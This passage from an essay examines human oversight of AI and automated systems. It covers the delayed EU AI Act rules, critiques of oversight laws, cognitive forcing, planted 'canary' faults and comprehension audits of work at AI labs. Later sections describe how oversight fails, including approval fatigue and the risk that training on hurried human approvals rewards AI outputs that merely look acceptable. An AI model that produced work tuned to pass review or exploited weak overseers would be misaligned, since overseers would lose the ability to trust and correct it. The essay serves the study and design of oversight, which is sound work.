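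None of these duties apply yet, because an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the high-risk rules. In *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the law firm Lewis Silkin describes the delay as the law's most consequential change. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The delay covers the part of the Act that contains Article 14, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

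Article 14 of the EU AI Act is unusual in mentioning automation bias, but it requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of it. Awareness helps a little. When Skitka taught students about automation errors, they followed fewer wrong instructions but overlooked just as many events that the aid hadn't announced. The article also sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer should catch, so a provider could supply clear instructions, a warning about bias and a stop button without anyone knowing whether the oversight works.

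### Can oversight rules make things worse?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world, and argues that none of their three approaches reliably protects people. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, but an agency can avoid this restriction by having an official rubber-stamp each decision. Fourteen emphasise human discretion, which relies on people knowing when to overrule an algorithm, and experiments suggest they do this badly. Seven call for "meaningful" human input but leave "meaningful" undefined.

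Green's more serious charge is that such rules can do harm by making it easier to adopt an algorithm that nobody should use. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. But judicial discretion doesn't make the score more accurate, and Green points out that the score is useless unless it changes some sentences, in which case it needs to be accurate enough to justify those changes.

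Human oversight can also shift blame from a faulty system to the people who review its output. After Detroit police arrested a man because of an incorrect facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Better review could not have made that system safe to rely on. Even if the investigators had rejected 80% of its wrong matches and accepted every right one, they would have accepted about 19 wrong matches and only 4 right ones out of every 100 they reviewed.

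There are several possible replies to Green. Much of the evidence concerns predictions that an official can't check at the time, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. A reviewer can run code or look up a citation, so oversight has a better chance of working there. People also sometimes correct algorithms. Green cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors. Finally, to show that oversight rules cause agencies to adopt bad algorithms, we'd need to know what the agencies would have done without those rules. Officials used human oversight as a defence in *Loomis* and in Detroit, which is suggestive but doesn't establish that the rules led to the adoption.

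Green wants to keep human oversight and says how well it can work at best is an open empirical question. Green proposes requiring agencies to publish evidence that an algorithm is suitable and that people can oversee it, and to win public approval, before using it. A software company could apply the evidence requirement to its own reviews by measuring how many faults they catch before counting them as a safeguard.

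### Five things a reviewer needs

The experiments on code review and automation suggest five conditions for a real check. A team could search its own records for the warning signs in the table.

| Condition | Evidence that it matters | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Programmers who caught a wrong assertion took 123 seconds on average, and those who approved one took 97 | Changes get longer but reviews don't |
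| Competence | Advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects, and beginners 17% | Nobody on the team could do the task without AI |
| Independent evidence | People who examined a particular requirement fixed the defect in 26 of 40 tasks, and the others in 2 of 31 | Reviewers see only the AI's own tests and summary |
| Authority to refuse | One developer kept code he doubted because rejecting it would waste the money spent on it | Reviewers have output targets to meet |
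| Feedback on misses | People fixed 28% of silent defects before learning how they had done, and 51% afterwards | Nobody knows how many faults reviewers miss |

Most of this evidence is indirect. For example, careful people may both take longer and catch more. The case for authority is the weakest because it rests on one developer's remark and common sense.

Authority can also backfire when the other conditions are missing. American judges can overrule the scores from risk-assessment tools, and Green cites studies in which they often did so to detain people the tool had recommended for release. They also tended to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Someone who has the power to refuse but lacks good evidence about the case may replace the system's errors with their own.

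A reviewer may also have an incentive to approve. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend that nobody should oversee work if they benefit from its approval, and that employers drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. At the company that set out to double its merged pull requests, every refusal made the target harder to reach. That doesn't prove anyone approved bad code to meet it, but a company that wants honest reviews should avoid creating that incentive.

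### Making people think before they see the answer

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think for themselves when they make a decision. For example, a reviewer might have to write down how many days February should have in 1900, 2000 and 2100 before opening the function that calculates month lengths. This takes a minute and gives the reviewer independent answers to check the AI's code against.

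In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three kinds of forcing on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates, and what to replace it with. A simulated AI made suggestions, but failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Of the others, some had to decide before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their answer, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some had to click a button to see it.

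| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient to replace, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient, over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing recovered almost half of the accuracy that people lost by seeing wrong suggestions. The gain from 8% to 27% is an effect size of 0.66, or about two-thirds of the typical spread in results. The three kinds of forcing didn't differ detectably from one another.

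However, overall accuracy rose by only one percentage point. It should have risen by nearly five if forcing had helped when the AI was wrong and made no difference when it was right. So people probably did slightly worse when the AI was right, perhaps because they had begun to doubt good suggestions too. Forcing is therefore most useful where following a wrong suggestion does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

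Participants found the system more complex with forcing, rating its complexity 2.95 out of 5 instead of 2.64. They also said they trusted it a little less and were slightly less willing to use it often, though both differences could be due to chance. Participants who liked or trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a company that chooses its review software by user satisfaction might end up with the version that helps its reviewers catch fewer mistakes.

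Forcing also helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than it helped others. When the AI was wrong, their share of fully correct answers rose from 2% to 11%. The others' share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Both groups became better at finding the ingredient to replace.

The time forcing takes depends on the method. A 30-second wait before each of a team's 300 weekly pull requests would take two and a half hours, or 5% of the team's 50 hours of reviewing. Writing down expected results would take longer, but would probably be more useful for code because it gives the reviewer a test to run. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) apply forcing to the plans that AI systems propose before starting a task, which would suit developers who treat an approved plan as proof of what the agent did.

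It is unclear whether the benefits of these methods last. De Jong (2026) notes in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that researchers have mostly tested them within a single session. Someone who has to fill in a text box before every approval may think carefully in the first week but be typing "looks fine" without much thought by the third month.

### Holding reviewers responsible

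People may check more carefully if they expect to answer for the result. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier, Skitka and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. Bodkin and colleagues don't report how large the effect was.

The finding concerns how accountable people feel, and naming someone as the responsible reviewer may not make them feel accountable. It could also make them too cautious. If a company punishes reviewers for approving bad code but not for rejecting good code, reviewers are safest rejecting anything doubtful. If reviewers have ten minutes for a change that needs an hour, holding them accountable mostly determines whom the company will blame. The scholar Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

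It would be fairer to hold reviewers responsible for what they can control, such as which tests they ran and what they left unchecked, and managers responsible for giving reviewers enough time.

### Planting faults to see who finds them

A team can measure how many faults its reviewers catch by adding known faults to the material they review. Mitchell and colleagues call these faults canaries, and suggest that a reviewer who misses several should get a break, a different task or more training. Airport security software similarly adds images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real luggage.

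Planting known faults could correct the mistake in the earlier example, where reviewers saw 800 outputs, caught 2.4 of the 8 faults and concluded that hardly any existed. Suppose their manager adds 40 outputs with known faults and the reviewers catch 12, or 30%. Dividing the 2.4 real faults they caught by 0.30 gives 8, the true number. At 20 minutes each, the extra outputs add about 13 hours to the 267 hours of reviewing.

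With 40 planted faults, the estimated catch rate could easily be off by 14 percentage points in either direction. It will also be too high if the planted faults are easier to spot than real ones. Reviewers would catch a missing refund and a `<=` in place of `<` at very different rates. The best faults to plant are probably slightly altered versions of real ones that reviewers missed before.

Planting faults may also keep people alert. In the example, it raises the share of faulty outputs from 1% to nearly 6%, and reviewers learn at once what they missed. The evidence that it improves alertness comes mainly from visual searches, where bursts of common targets helped but also caused more false alarms. Mitchell and colleagues propose planted faults for overseeing AI agents but report no trial of them. They warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer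 might use the results to judge performance. Reviewers who know this have a reason to look for planted faults instead of real ones. The team also has to remove every planted fault before it reaches users.

### Asking people to explain what they approved

Planted faults can show whether reviewers notice errors, but not whether anyone understands the finished system. Bodkin and colleagues worry about that understanding in companies that use AI to build more AI. Anthropic reported that by August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning that Claude completed most of a task while a person supervised and approved the outputs. That definition doesn't require the person to understand the work.

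Their proposal, which they call a comprehension audit, resembles the oral examination for a doctorate. It has four main steps:

1. **Selection.** Independent auditors with access to the company's code and records choose a piece of work, such as a new training method or a finished experiment. They choose some at random and others because of warning signs, such as very little human review. They prepare in secret and then give the people responsible too little notice to cram.
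2. **Questioning.** In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, the team explains what the work does, why they designed it that way, how it can fail and what changed along the way. They may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse the work or answer questions. They have to say if they learned something only after they had approved the work.
3. **Grading.** The team passes if, for every important aspect, at least one person understands it well enough. A gap in a less important area leads to a conditional pass with a deadline for fixing it. A single critical gap is enough for a failure. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does beyond what the field already knows.
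4. **Consequences.** After a failure, the company must pause the release of anything that depends on the work until the team can show that it understands it. Repeated failures can cost the whole unit its permission to release and force it to withdraw earlier versions. Teams can appeal, and managers may not punish individuals for a poor result.

The auditors don't have to examine everything to find a widespread problem. If a quarter of all pieces of work would fail, a random one passes with probability 0.75, and 17 independent ones all pass with probability

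> 0.75¹⁷ ≈ 0.0075

so 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% of the work would fail, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance.

This calculation assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognise only half, the chance of finding a failure in 17 audits drops to about 90%. Even with perfect auditors, 17 passes in a row wouldn't show that failures are rare, because a failure rate of up to about 16% would still be plausible at the usual 95% confidence level.

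No company has tried these audits. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of at least 22 audits over about three months. They estimate that it would take 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, or roughly 45 auditor hours and 7 staff hours per audit, not counting training and setup. This would be a large expense for an ordinary software team but a small one for a leading AI laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but neither has agreed to have them test what its staff understand.

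If no team failed the pilot, the organisers couldn't tell whether the staff understood their work or the auditors had asked easy questions. To find out, they could include a few teams that had spent only a day studying somebody else's work, without telling the auditors which ones. If those teams passed too, the audit would be too easy.

A pass would not mean that the work is correct. Under the grading rules, errors of scientific judgement don't count as failures of understanding, so a team could explain a flawed experiment perfectly and pass. The benefit is that somebody will know where to look when something goes wrong.

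### Should people stop reviewing routine work?

These remedies all try to improve human review, but another option is to do less of it. In July 2026, Boris Cherny, who created the coding agent Claude Code, described stages of AI adoption. In the most advanced stage, hundreds or thousands of agents work at once, most of them started by Claude, and "you steer by intent and monitor by exception". Cherny placed Anthropic one stage earlier but said it was moving towards this one. Bodkin and colleagues object that none of the later stages includes a check that people understand the work.

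The case for dropping routine review is fairly strong. When reviewers have to look at everything, they skim, so approval without comment is weak evidence that the work is sound. They might catch more if they spent the same hours writing specifications, examining high-risk changes and dealing with problems flagged by automatic checks. This is especially attractive for formal proofs, because an expert's time is much better spent on 26,000 lines of specifications than on 6.5 million lines of proof.

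Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents are making people worse at overseeing them, an effect they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents produce plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can follow, and they ask for permission so often that people approve without reading. People also get less practice at the work they are supposed to judge. Developers may treat each approval as a sign of success when they train the next model, which would reward outputs that are easy to approve without careful checking.

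They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as they happen. Another objection is that better-aligned systems will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has yet shown this, and that training on the preferences of tired reviewers could make matters worse.

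Mitchell and colleagues give a convincing account of approval fatigue, but their claim of lasting damage goes further than the evidence, much of which concerns learners or short periods of use. Their predicted feedback loop with training is plausible, and the results when Wen and colleagues trained small models for human approval support it. But Mitchell and colleagues don't show it happening in current products.

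The two camps also disagree less than they first appear to. Mitchell and colleagues want clear limits within which agents can act without asking, so that people can save their attention for decisions that need judgement. They favour reviewing related changes together and having software check whatever doesn't require judgement. A team could stop reading most routine changes and still follow all of that advice.

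Human approval is a real check if the changes that need human attention reliably reach reviewers. Silent defects pass the automatic checks, and even the best AI reviewers miss some of them. A team that looks only at flagged changes is trusting whatever does the flagging, so it should also give careful reviewers a random sample of the unflagged ones. That would show how much the flagging misses and give people regular practice at reading code they didn't write.

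Some exceptions also have to reach a person before the agent acts. The team can correct a faulty month function after an agent merges it, but a later review can't restore a deleted customer database that had no backup. Actions like that need someone's permission every time, and the person is more likely to read the request if the agent hasn't asked 50 times that day for permission to run the tests.
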